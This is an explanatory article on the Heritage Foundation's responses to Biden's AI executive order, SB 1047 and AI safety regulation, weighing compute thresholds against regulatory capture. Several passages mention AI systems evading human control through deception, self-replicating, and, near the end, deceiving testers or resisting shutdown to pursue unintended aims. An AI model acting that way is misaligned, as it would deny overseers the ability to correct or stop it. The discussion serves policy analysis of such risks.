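# The Heritage Foundation's response to Biden's AI executive order and to federal AI regulation

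## What did Biden's AI order require, and who at Heritage responded?

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set out his administration's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). It required companies building the largest AI models to tell the federal government about their training plans, security and safety test results. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. One of the order's early critics worked at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, and his colleagues later took positions on several other proposals to regulate AI.

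An executive order instructs federal agencies and has the force of law, but Congress does not vote on it. Six weeks after Biden signed the AI order, the Congressional Research Service noted in *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023) that a president may therefore amend or revoke any earlier order, including a predecessor's.

### The reporting rules

Most of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed agencies to write guidance, study risks, and report back to the president, but Section 4.2 applied to private companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of certain models and owners of very large computing clusters.

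These developers were companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models. A model is the trained core of an AI system, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. A dual-use foundation model had at least tens of billions of parameters, was trained on broad data, generally using self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), and was useful across a wide range of contexts. It also performed well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. The last example is the closest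 the definition comes to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards to keep end users from exploiting these capabilities.

These companies had to report on an ongoing basis about their current and planned training, and about the physical and digital security that protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and held the weights of a finished model and how they guarded them, since anyone who copies the weights can run the model. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and explain what they had done to meet their safety objectives.

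The tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report whatever tests they had run on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's possible self-replication. Section 4.2 required companies to disclose results, but it set no pass mark and gave no official the power to stop a release. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, described the policy in stronger terms, telling the Associated Press in January 2024 that the government had an interest in knowing whether systems were safe before release and that "companies need to meet that bar". The remark appears in a Fox News report by Lee (2024), *Biden's push to regulate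 new tech is 'misguided,' expert warns*.

Biden's order required any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

The order left the Commerce Department to define which models and clusters counted, and to update the definition regularly. Until the department did so, the order used compute thresholds. A model counted if its training had used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23, a thousand times fewer, if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. A cluster counted if its machines sat in a single data centre, were connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that maximum, a cluster would need about eleven and a half days to perform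 10^26 operations, though real training runs are slower.

The order's definition concerns dangerous abilities, which a developer can establish only by testing. Its thresholds use amounts of computing as a stand-in for those abilities, and a developer can estimate these amounts before training begins. This makes early reporting possible, but it will cover some harmless models and may miss a dangerous one that took less computing to train. Heritage later objected to this substitution.

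Section 4.2 also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The legal authority for these rules was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require reports from American developers. The Congressional Research Service judged that section 4.2 "most likely" drew on Title VII of the act, which lets the government compel companies to provide information. If so, the administration was using the act's power to collect information rather than its better-known powers to steer production. A commentator cited by the service noted that presidents typically use the act in national emergencies. At a U.S. House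 hearing in March 2024, a member objected that Congress "wisely has not authorized" the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies. The objection has some force because the order applied a defence statute to commercial products that had no military customer, but the order's definition of a covered model centred on weapons, cyberattacks and other security threats.

### Standards, civil rights and competition

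Critics also attacked parts of the order that put no direct duty on developers. Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for safe AI development, benchmarks for auditing dangerous capabilities and procedures for red-team testing, to promote "consensus industry standards". The US AI Safety Institute, often grouped with the order, had a separate legal basis, although the administration set it up on the same day, as The Conference Board, a business research group, noted in January 2025.

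Section 2(d) committed the administration to "advancing equity and civil rights" through its AI policy, and later sections assigned agencies work on discrimination in hiring, housing, lending and criminal justice. Conservatives strongly disliked this part. The critics in the Washington Examiner's *What Biden's artificial intelligence executive order does on equity and diversity* were from the Manhattan Institute and America First Legal, not Heritage.

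Two further provisions matter for arguments that Heritage staff made later. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024) explained in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* that section 5.3 called on agencies to use their powers to keep dominant firms from undermining smaller rivals in AI, and directed support to small businesses. The drafters therefore had at least some concern about regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Section 4.6 gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on the risks and benefits of open-weight models and then report to the president with recommendations. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of such models, which Heritage authors usually call "open source". The section placed no restrictions on them.

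### From signing to revocation

The 90-day deadline for the reporting rules was 28 January 2024. The White House AI Council met the next day to review progress, and the Associated Press reported that the administration would now start implementing the requirement that developers disclose their safety test results. Lee's article, which relays that report, doesn't name any company that had filed or describe any filing. It is evidence that the duty took effect, but it doesn't show how much information the government received.

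The White House issued fact sheets on the order's progress in January, March, April, July and October 2024, according to the implementation tracker kept by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). In September the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation that would have made reporting requirements permanent for advanced models and computing clusters. On 7 October the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), another conservative group, filed a formal comment asking the bureau to withdraw the proposal. The group argued that the rule abused the Defense Production Act, burdened developers and endangered their proprietary information.

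Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, and signed his own AI order three days later. The Conference Board observed that by then federal agencies had finished much of the work Biden had assigned them, including developing safety principles.

### Heritage's technology centre

Heritage opened a Center for Technology Policy during the coronavirus pandemic. Its first director was Klon Kitchen, a former national security adviser to Senator Ben Sasse, according to George Mason University's *Heritage Foundation Launches Center for Technology Policy*. The center originally focused on national security. In April 2021, it was part of Heritage's institute for national security and foreign policy. Heritage announced two new hires for the center that month, citing "Big Tech censorship" and Chinese cyber aggression as reasons for expanding it (Heritage Foundation,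 2021).

One of those hires was Kara Frederick, who had spent six years as a counterterrorism analyst at the Department of Defense, helped create Facebook's counterterrorism analysis programme, and then studied technology and surveillance at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. By May 2022 Frederick was director of what was now called the Tech Policy Center (America's Future, event notice for *Tech Policy with Kara Frederick*, 2022). Frederick still held the post in April 2024, when the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) published a witness biography, but has since left Heritage.

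Jake Denton worked under Frederick as a research associate, writing mostly about large technology companies and China. He had graduated from American University in 2021. In February 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, named him its chief technology officer, Godoy reported for Reuters.

Daniel Cochrane was a senior research associate at the centre in April 2025. He had come from Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group, and the Heritage Foundation's *Daniel Cochrane* page lists tech censorship, surveillance and the protection of children online among his subjects. Wes Hodges became acting director while the unit was still called the Tech Policy Center. It had its present name, the Center for Technology and the Human Person, by 23 July 2025, when Hodges, still acting director, praised the Trump administration's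 AI Action Plan in a statement (Heritage Foundation, 2025).

Autumn Dorsey, a visiting research associate, wrote *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* for the renamed centre in December 2025 (Dorsey, 2025). The paper discusses preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Bret Swanson was the last to arrive. Heritage announced him as director on 1 June 2026, more than sixteen months after Biden's order had lapsed (The Heritage Foundation, 2026). He had run a technology research firm since 2008 and had spent a decade as a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, an older think tank of the free-market right.

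Because of this staff turnover, a remark from 2024 and an essay from 2026 may not reflect a single institutional view. Heritage has, however, published a policy priority in its own name. *Restore Digital Sovereignty* accuses the largest technology companies of behaving "as an enemy of the people" and promises to hold them to account through antitrust and other laws while fostering competition and "cutting-edge innovation". These commitments gave Heritage reasons both to welcome and to fear a rule that applied only to the biggest AI developers.

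### What Heritage published about the order

Heritage's direct response to the order was limited to comments that Denton gave to Fox News Digital, which Lee published on 30 January 2024, three months after the signing and just as the reporting rules took effect. Denton faulted the order for regulating by model size and computing power rather than "actual use case". That phrase points to use-based regulation, meaning rules aimed at what people use an AI system for, whatever the size of the model.

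Heritage appears not to have published a report, filed a formal comment or testified on the order. The publication list on Heritage's *Jake Denton* page, which runs from 2022 to April 2024, has no title on the order, and neither does Frederick's list on the same site. The R Street Institute, the Cato Institute and the Abundance Institute, all sceptical of heavy regulation, supplied witnesses for a House committee's hearing on the order on 21 March 2024, but Heritage did not. The centre does take part in formal proceedings on subjects that interest it. In August 2025 it sent the Department of Education a comment on AI in schools (Heritage Foundation, 2025), with research findings on the impact of screens.

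The closest thing to a statement of Heritage's thinking at the time is an opinion piece from 11 October 2023, nineteen days before Biden signed the order. In *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI*, Frederick and Denton (2023) opposed working with Beijing on AI governance, but they wanted "appropriate guardrails" that reflected American values, a stronger American presence in international standards bodies, and companies willing to open-source parts of their technology so that outsiders could find potential misuses. They also urged Congress to promote explainable AI, meaning methods that show how a system reached its output, so that the people it affects could audit it.

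Heritage did not publish a full-length paper on AI policy until June 2026. *Technology and the Human Person*, by Swanson and Jay Richards, a Heritage vice president, covers topics from data centres to bioethics. It mentions the Biden administration's approach to AI safety in passing and never names the order.

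## What did Heritage say was wrong with the order's approach?

In Lee's Fox News report of January 2024, Jake Denton called the order's focus on size over use "misguided" and expected the rules to burden companies "without meaningfully improving accountability or transparency". He also thought the reporting duties were so loosely defined that officials would enforce them selectively, and that regulators knew far less than the companies and so couldn't oversee them effectively.

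Denton made a fuller case against compute thresholds in *California's Gift to Big Tech*, a June 2024 Heritage Foundation article about a California bill, SB 1047. The bill, which never became law, used the same 10^26 threshold as Biden's order.

### The threshold in SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, said SB 1047 would restrain the largest companies and leave startups alone. According to Denton, the original version covered models above the threshold as well as models of similar performance. He objected that the second test was vague enough to catch smaller developers. His complaint is fair, because a developer can estimate the operations in a training run beforehand but can't be sure how well the model will perform until it has been trained.

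Legislators then dropped the similar-performance test and required a covered model to have cost more than $100 million to train. Denton thought this was not enough. He wrote that the reporting duties would still weigh on "developers with meager resources", and that the bill created an enforcement office, the Frontier Model Division, that could demand compliance from companies of any size. He did not explain how such a developer could spend $100 million training a model. The cost test also corrects a weakness of compute thresholds that Heim and Koessler acknowledged in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies can afford to train models that exceed a fixed compute threshold, but a fixed cost threshold still exempts them.

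Denton also got the unit wrong. He described the threshold as 10^26 "Floating Point Operations Per Second", which is a rate, but the threshold applies to the total operations in a training run.

The order's threshold for models, 10^26 operations, is a total, while its separate threshold for computing clusters, 10^20 operations per second, is a rate. A cluster running at that speed reaches 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. A cluster a tenth as fast would need about 116 days, and the model it trained would still meet the model threshold. If 10^26 were a rate, a developer would need a machine a million times faster than the first cluster. Heim and Koessler give the peak speed of Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used in AI, as 312 trillion operations per second, so that machine would need about 320 billion A100s, and the rule would have covered nobody.

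Denton added that only a handful of advanced companies and systems, "such as OpenAI's GPT-4", had this level of computing power within reach. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. Epoch labels the estimate low-precision, but the true figure would have to be almost five times as high for GPT-4 to qualify. When Denton wrote, the threshold applied to models that companies were still planning. The first model to exceed it, according to Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order.

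The exact number of models now above 10^26 operations is hard to determine because developers often keep their training compute secret, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative noted in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 contains 33 models at or above 10^25 operations but only two above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. A later Epoch summary puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. In May 2025, Epoch's researchers projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030. At that pace, regulators would have to oversee many more models or keep raising the threshold.

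### Size and use

Denton's deeper objection was that SB 1047 rested on the "faulty premise" that a model's size or power makes it inherently dangerous. He proposed rules on how people use a model, and gave privacy violations as an example of a risk to target.

Heim and Koessler partly agree, calling compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and an even cruder one for its risks. But they think a regulator needs a way to choose which models to examine before anyone knows what those models can do. Larger training runs tend to reduce a model's errors, and fewer errors tend to go with greater capability. Compute is also easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to trigger notification and testing, but generally not to decide which safeguards a model needs.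 Section 4.2 of the order mostly followed this pattern, because crossing the threshold triggered reporting.

Rules on use also come late for some harms. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Anderljung and Korinek agreed that such rules can handle many problems, and noted that cyberattacks, criminal impersonation and the release of dangerous pathogens are already illegal. They wanted oversight to begin earlier because developers don't know everything their models can do. GPT-3 was widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone discovered how much it helped to tell a model to think step by step. Users also find ways around safeguards. Anderljung and Korinek cited a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

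The choice between these approaches depends largely on which harms a regulator is trying to prevent. A privacy law can punish a company that misuses personal data, whatever the size of its model, and deter others. Punishment is a poor remedy for a biological attack, so the case for finding out beforehand whether a model could help someone carry one out is stronger. Denton's article does not discuss such harms, although they were central to the order's definition of a covered model.

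Biden's order also included measures aimed at how AI is used. It assigned agencies to work on AI in hiring, housing and lending, and Anderljung and Korinek note that it called for standards under which DNA synthesis companies would screen customer orders for dangerous pathogens. Denton's description fits the reporting rules much better than the order as a whole.

Later events have added support for his doubts about size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch's finding that OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than to pretrain its predecessor. Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only this stage, partly because later refinement used little compute, but they also cited estimates that refinement could improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A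 developer can therefore make a more capable model without a bigger pretraining run. This is a reason to add capability tests to a compute threshold, but it doesn't show that rules on use would catch what the threshold misses.

The Biden administration also went beyond using compute as a filter. The law firm Mintz (2025) described a January 2025 export rule that required a licence for advanced closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a presumption that officials would refuse it. The rule did not control open-weight models. The number of operations largely determined the restriction, which is what Heim and Koessler had advised against. Denton's criticism applies more strongly to this rule than to the order's reporting duties.

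### Vague duties and ill-informed regulators

Parts of the order were loosely worded, as Denton said. A model could count as a dual-use foundation model if someone could "easily" modify it to perform well at dangerous tasks, and companies had to supply information about safety and reliability beyond the listed items. Officials first applied these terms on 26 January 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models, according to the department's proposed reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). Officials thus had some discretion over which companies to survey.

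The proposed rule was more specific, requiring companies to report every quarter on that quarter's activities and their plans for the next six months. A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as a proposal in November. Trump revoked the order two months later, so Denton's prediction of selective enforcement was never properly tested.

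His preferred approach might not have left officials with less discretion. Two officials who count the same operations should reach the same total, but they could easily disagree about the main use of a general-purpose chatbot, because the same person may use it to write a letter and to look for flaws in software.

Denton's point about regulators' ignorance is as much an argument for reporting as against it, because regulators who know less than companies can narrow the gap by requiring them to share information. A Commerce Department spokesperson called the requirement an "information-gathering exercise", according to Chatterjee and Bordelon's Politico article *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024).

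Reports would not have closed the gap, however, because companies would have been reporting on their own tests and officials needed the skill to judge the results. Anderljung and Korinek supported the reporting rules but wrote that regulators would need "substantial expertise" to understand the reports. They also doubted that the government had enough power to act if a company reported a dangerous model and planned to release it anyway. They concluded that the government needed more authority, whereas Denton concluded that the rules would achieve little. Denton was largely right about transparency, since the bureau planned to keep the reports confidential and the public would have learned little from them directly.

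### Compliance costs and innovation

Denton did not estimate what the order would cost companies. The critics at a March 2024 hearing did not either in their opening remarks, according to the transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Representative Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, warned that having to share valuable data with the government "could scare away would-be innovators" or drive them abroad. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute compared the United States with Europe, saying that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies were American and crediting the light regulation that Congress and the Clinton administration had chosen in the 1990s. His comparison is weak evidence about a duty to file reports on a few very large models, because it concerns decades of regulation of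 the whole digital economy, and Europe and the United States differ in many other ways.

The order's costs may be modest. Anderljung and Korinek thought that training a frontier model would soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so the companies affected could afford some paperwork. Developers were also already doing much of the testing. The R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, published on the day of the signing, acknowledges that they regularly ran red-team tests. Phil Siegel, the founder of a preparedness group, told Lee that the order "doesn't have much teeth – yet" because nobody had agreed on a standard for testing models.

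Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a period that includes the fifteen months the order was in effect. This estimate does not support the claim that the reporting rules held back the largest developers, but it cannot rule out harm, since a long-run average could hide a small delay and nobody can observe what companies would have done without the order.

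Mace, citing John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, also warned that a government list of the country's largest AI projects and computing clusters would be a valuable target for foreign spies and hackers. The proposed rule would have the bureau treat submissions as confidential, but that legal duty would not prevent hacking. The risk would exist even if the reports cost companies almost nothing to prepare.

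### What Frederick and Denton had proposed

In an article of 11 October 2023, before the order was issued, Frederick and Denton responded to Biden's promise to work with "our competitors" to harness AI for good. They argued that the United States and China had no common vision for the technology on which to base joint rules. They wrote that China's government used AI to flag people for detention in Xinjiang and had 296 surveillance relationships in 96 countries. They also feared that cooperation on AI development would strengthen the Chinese military.

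The order was meant to strengthen America's role in setting international standards, as Frederick and Denton wanted. R Street quoted the order's call to "accelerate development and implementation of vital AI standards with international partners" but found few details. But the administration did not take the approach to China that Frederick and Denton wanted. The United States and China were among 28 governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at Britain's AI Safety Summit, which opened two days after Biden signed the order. The declaration expressed shared concern and did not create the joint rules that Frederick and Denton feared most.

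Their example of partial open release was a smaller version of the language model GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019. The order did not ask companies to do the same, and only set up a consultation on open-weight models. Anderljung and Korinek called the open release of models behind the frontier an important public good, but urged great restraint with the most advanced ones. The smaller GPT-2 is a much better precedent for releasing models behind the frontier than for releasing the most advanced ones.

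Frederick and Denton's last proposal was that Congress promote explainable AI. In the order, the White House acknowledged AI's "opacity and complexity" but relied mainly on testing, monitoring after release and labels for AI-generated content. Testing can show that a model behaves dangerously without explaining why. Explainability would help with that, but Frederick and Denton named no method for achieving it and no rule for Congress to pass. They also wanted developers to design the technology so that humans could understand its outputs. That requirement would apply to how developers build a system regardless of its use, which is in tension with Denton's complaint three months later that the order focused too little on how AI is used.

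### The Defense Production Act

Many conservatives also argued that Biden had misused the Defense Production Act by using a law meant to increase production to regulate instead. "The Defense Production Act is about production — it has it in the title", Thierer told Chatterjee and Bordelon. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said that AI was not a national emergency. At the March hearing, Mace called the use of the act "quite frankly, illegal" and cited a letter in which 20 state attorneys general made the same argument. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation had begun requesting government records on the matter two weeks after the signing, as it announced in *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI* (2023). It later sued to obtain them.

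Mehra (2025) made the argument at greater length in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Presidents had mostly used the act to secure physical goods in a crisis, from minerals during the Korean War to ventilators during the coronavirus pandemic, whereas Biden was using it to collect information about dangers that might never appear. Mehra also argued that many of the order's concerns, such as discrimination and lost jobs, had no direct connection to national security.

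The Commerce Department replied in its proposed rule that the act lets the president obtain information "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer it, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI models, so the department said it needed to know which advanced models existed and whether they were reliable and secure. This reading is plausible, and Mehra conceded that Biden had "plausibly derived" his authority for the disclosure rules from the same clause. Mehra's point about discrimination and jobs is weaker than it looks, because its supporting quotations come from the order's general statements of purpose, not Section 4.2. But the department's reading has no obvious limit, since the armed forces can use almost any important technology.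 Trump revoked the order before a court settled the question.

No one at Heritage appears to have made this argument about AI. Denton did not mention the act in his comments to Lee, and Chatterjee and Bordelon's survey of the order's conservative opponents does not mention Heritage. Heritage staff had, however, accused Biden of abusing the act to support green energy. Clark and Hermanson (2022), in *Biden Abuses Executive Authority to Pursue His Environmental Agenda*, called its use to boost production of solar panels and heat pumps "an egregious misuse of executive power". E.J. Antoni, a Heritage research fellow, made a similar charge to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Those complaints concerned government support for production, and Clark and Hermanson's main point was that solar panels contributed little to national defence. To extend the argument to the AI order, Heritage would have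 had to address the separate power to demand information and a list of dangers that began with weapons of mass destruction.

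## How did Heritage weigh AI safety arguments against regulatory capture?

Heritage's writers worried much more about regulatory capture than about the dangers that AI safety rules address. Between 2024 and 2026, they argued that such rules would hand AI to a few companies with close ties to government. They wrote little about whether people could lose control of an advanced system.

### The capture argument

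In their argument, large developers first ask the government to impose licensing or safety duties. Complying costs about the same whatever a company's size, so the burden falls hardest on small firms and developers of open-weight models. Some of them give up, and the few companies left depend on the government's goodwill, so officials can influence what their AI systems may say.

Bret Swanson gave the fullest version of the regulatory capture argument in a 2023 newsletter essay, Infonomena's *A License to Compute Would Concentrate Computation and Speech, Stifling Both*, three years before Heritage hired him. He expected startups to struggle with the legal requirements and to rely even more on the data centres of the largest companies, which would become gatekeepers. Political forces would easily capture such an oligopoly, he wrote, "and vice versa". His main precedent was the Cybersecurity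 and Infrastructure Security Agency. By his account, it began by protecting networks from hackers, expanded its remit to the country's "cognitive infrastructure", and ended up pressing social media companies to suppress true statements about Covid-19 and voting. This example supports the fear of political control, but not the claim that compliance costs would shrink the market.

A fixed compliance cost does burden smaller developers more. A $2 million cost, for example, would add 2% to a $100 million training budget and 40% to a $5 million one. But a size threshold removes this problem by exempting the smaller developer.

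Open-weight developers face a different problem, which money doesn't solve. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor it for misuse and withdraw a dangerous version, but a developer can do neither once it has published the weights. A rule requiring both would in effect ban the open release of any model it covered, so this is the strongest part of the capture argument.

### Safety as a cover for control

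Jake Denton applied the argument to government safety institutes in the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Shouldn’t Go the Way of Europe on AI* (May 2024). The American and British AI Safety Institutes had just agreed to research safety together and develop policy recommendations. Denton saw this as a barely disguised bid to control "what AI systems can say and do". He gave no example of either institute trying to restrict what a model said. Both institutes were still testing models under new names in 2026, and much of that work measured how well the models could hack computers.

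Denton's main evidence came from the European Union's AI Act. The act lets the European Commission classify a general-purpose model as a "systemic risk" because of its "high impact capabilities", or by the Commission's own decision. Denton thought these terms were vague enough to cover open projects. He accepted that demanding more transparency from some private companies was reasonable, but he wanted open-source developers treated differently because outsiders can already inspect and improve their models.

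He also wrote, incorrectly, that the act failed to distinguish open models from closed ones. The act exempts open-source general-purpose models from several duties unless they pose a systemic risk. Denton presented the French developer Mistral as a victim of regulation, quoting its warning that the act "could kill our company", but Mistral had also lobbied to shape the rules on open models in its own favour. According to Wei, Ezell and colleagues in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Mistral's co-founder Cédric O, formerly a senior French official, pushed for a provision that would exempt the company.

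Denton added that AI-related lobbying had risen by 185% in 2023, mostly because a handful of technology giants wanted licensing rules that would hurt competitors. He didn't give a source or explain what the figure counted. Wei and colleagues cite a separate count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% that year, with industry hiring 85% of those in Washington. These figures show that lobbying surged and that companies dominated it, but not what the companies asked for. A congressional staffer told the researchers that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

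By March 2025 the emphasis had moved from competition to ideology. In *“Green Computing” and Woke AI Is a Gift to China*, Cochrane and Dorsey (2025) attacked what they called "AI safetyism" and gave two examples. They argued that European plans to cut the technology industry's carbon emissions would deprive Western companies of energy. They also criticized a report for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, that called for "affirmative action across the AI ecosystem", which they said would make Western companies' models less truthful. They argued that both would help China.

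Cochrane and Dorsey made no argument about compliance costs or small firms. They also used "safety" quite differently from Biden's order, which used it to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Someone could accept everything they wrote about diversity and carbon targets and still want developers to test for those dangers.

In July 2026, Swanson, by then director of Heritage's technology centre, returned to the subject of competition. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, he called a partnership between government and "Big AI", under the guise of safety, "the ultimate threat" (Swanson, 2026). He suspected that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was getting the regulatory capture it wanted, with rules that protected one or two leading companies and kept newcomers out.

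His example doesn't fit that suspicion well. Swanson wrote that after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was dangerous in cyberattacks, the White House blocked Fable, the version Anthropic considered safer, and the company protested. The government had restricted a product of the firm that was supposed to benefit. Such controls might later hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, but Swanson named no newcomer that they had hurt.

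### What companies asked for

Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Denton called a gift to Big Tech. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after legislators adopted many of them, told Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it the following month.

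Most of the biggest companies opposed the bill, but their opposition does not refute the capture argument. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed federal licensing to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Meta published the weights of its leading models, so it had the same reason to object as the open developers whom Denton wanted to protect. Anthropic did influence the bill, but its amendments weakened it by reducing officials' power to act before any harm had occurred, whereas Denton had warned of companies making rules stricter.

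In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. Most of the experts feared that industry would bring about weak regulation or none. The researchers define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers, so a company that persuades Congress to pass no law may have captured it. Only three experts discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them, an economist, thought the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs billions of dollars.

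The interviews cannot settle the matter, because the sample is small, the researchers chose it partly for convenience, and most of those interviewed did not think that capture had already happened in the United States. But they do show that Heritage's writers considered only one way capture might happen. The experts also described how companies influence policy without asking for strict rules. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they pointed to agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems and solutions officials consider. The companies' themes included the race with China, the economic value of open-source models, and the case for regulating individual uses of AI instead of general-purpose systems.

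Denton used all three arguments. That doesn't mean he was speaking for industry or that the arguments are wrong. But Heritage's writers were less careful when they took a company's interest in safety rules as evidence that the danger was exaggerated.

A company can profit from a law that addresses a real danger, as a smoke alarm manufacturer would from a law requiring an alarm in every home. The manufacturer's interest is a good reason to examine the law's wording and to seek evidence about fires from someone else. The danger of fire still wouldn't justify a law that only that manufacturer's alarms could satisfy. Similarly, the danger of an AI system depends on what it can do and how it behaves, while the merit of a rule also depends on whom it covers, what it costs and whether it reduces that danger.

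Some writers considered both AI safety and regulatory capture. In *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, urged Congress to begin with existential risk and also to prevent "anticompetitive regulatory moats". Frank suggested a chief AI safety officer for companies above a certain size or level of risk, and clearer guidance from the Federal Trade Commission on mergers between AI companies. Frank admitted that there were few mature ideas for limiting extinction risk, but did not think this was a reason to ignore the risk.

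### Existential risk in the 2026 paper

Swanson and Jay Richards discussed existential risk in a few paragraphs of their June 2026 Heritage Foundation paper, *Technology and the Human Person*. They wrote that two opposing camps dominated public discussion of AI safety. One was the "effective altruists", whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good. Swanson and Richards called them "secular doomers" and said they feared "sentient killer robots", self-multiplying AI systems and a dangerous superintelligence, and wanted governments and international bodies to intervene aggressively. The other was the "accelerationists", who expected AI's benefits to far outweigh its risks and did not want to slow down for the sake of privacy or ethics.

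Swanson and Richards looked for a "Golden Mean". They recommended "balanced, U.S.-sovereign safeguards" and opposed both global controls and "reckless dismissal of concerns". They did not describe any such safeguard or explain how a government would know which systems needed one. They rejected calls to pause AI, arguing that the United States had to stay ahead of its adversaries.

Swanson and Richards described people who fear losing control of AI, but they did not answer the technical case for that fear. The case does not require sentient machines. Developers train a model by rewarding results that score well, and they cannot fully check what aims or habits the model acquires. A capable system with an aim its developers did not intend might deceive its testers or resist being shut down because doing so helps it reach that aim. Swanson and Richards did not argue that better training would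 prevent this or that people would always notice in time. They offered only a general trust in "human ingenuity". Their stated purpose was to describe the debate, which partly excuses the omission, but they still placed the worried camp at an extreme without examining its reasons.

The worry extended beyond one movement. CSIS noted that hundreds of AI researchers and other prominent figures signed a 2023 statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. Swanson and Richards acknowledged that people across the political spectrum shared concerns about safety.

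Swanson and Richards also claimed that safety worries "nearly ground AI to a halt during the Biden Administration". They gave no source, and the evidence suggests otherwise. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 while Biden was president, and developers kept rapidly increasing the computing power they used for training. Two pages later, the paper cites the investor Marc Andreessen, who told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the administration had come close to restricting AI to two or three government-approved providers. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and lobbied against SB 1047. The paper also cites his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" when describing the accelerationists, so its source for the claim about approved providers comes from one of the two camps that Swanson and Richards rejected.

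The paper's first page carries a notice that nothing in it necessarily reflects the Heritage Foundation's views. The paper's middle path is therefore the position of two senior staff members, and Heritage has not formally adopted it.

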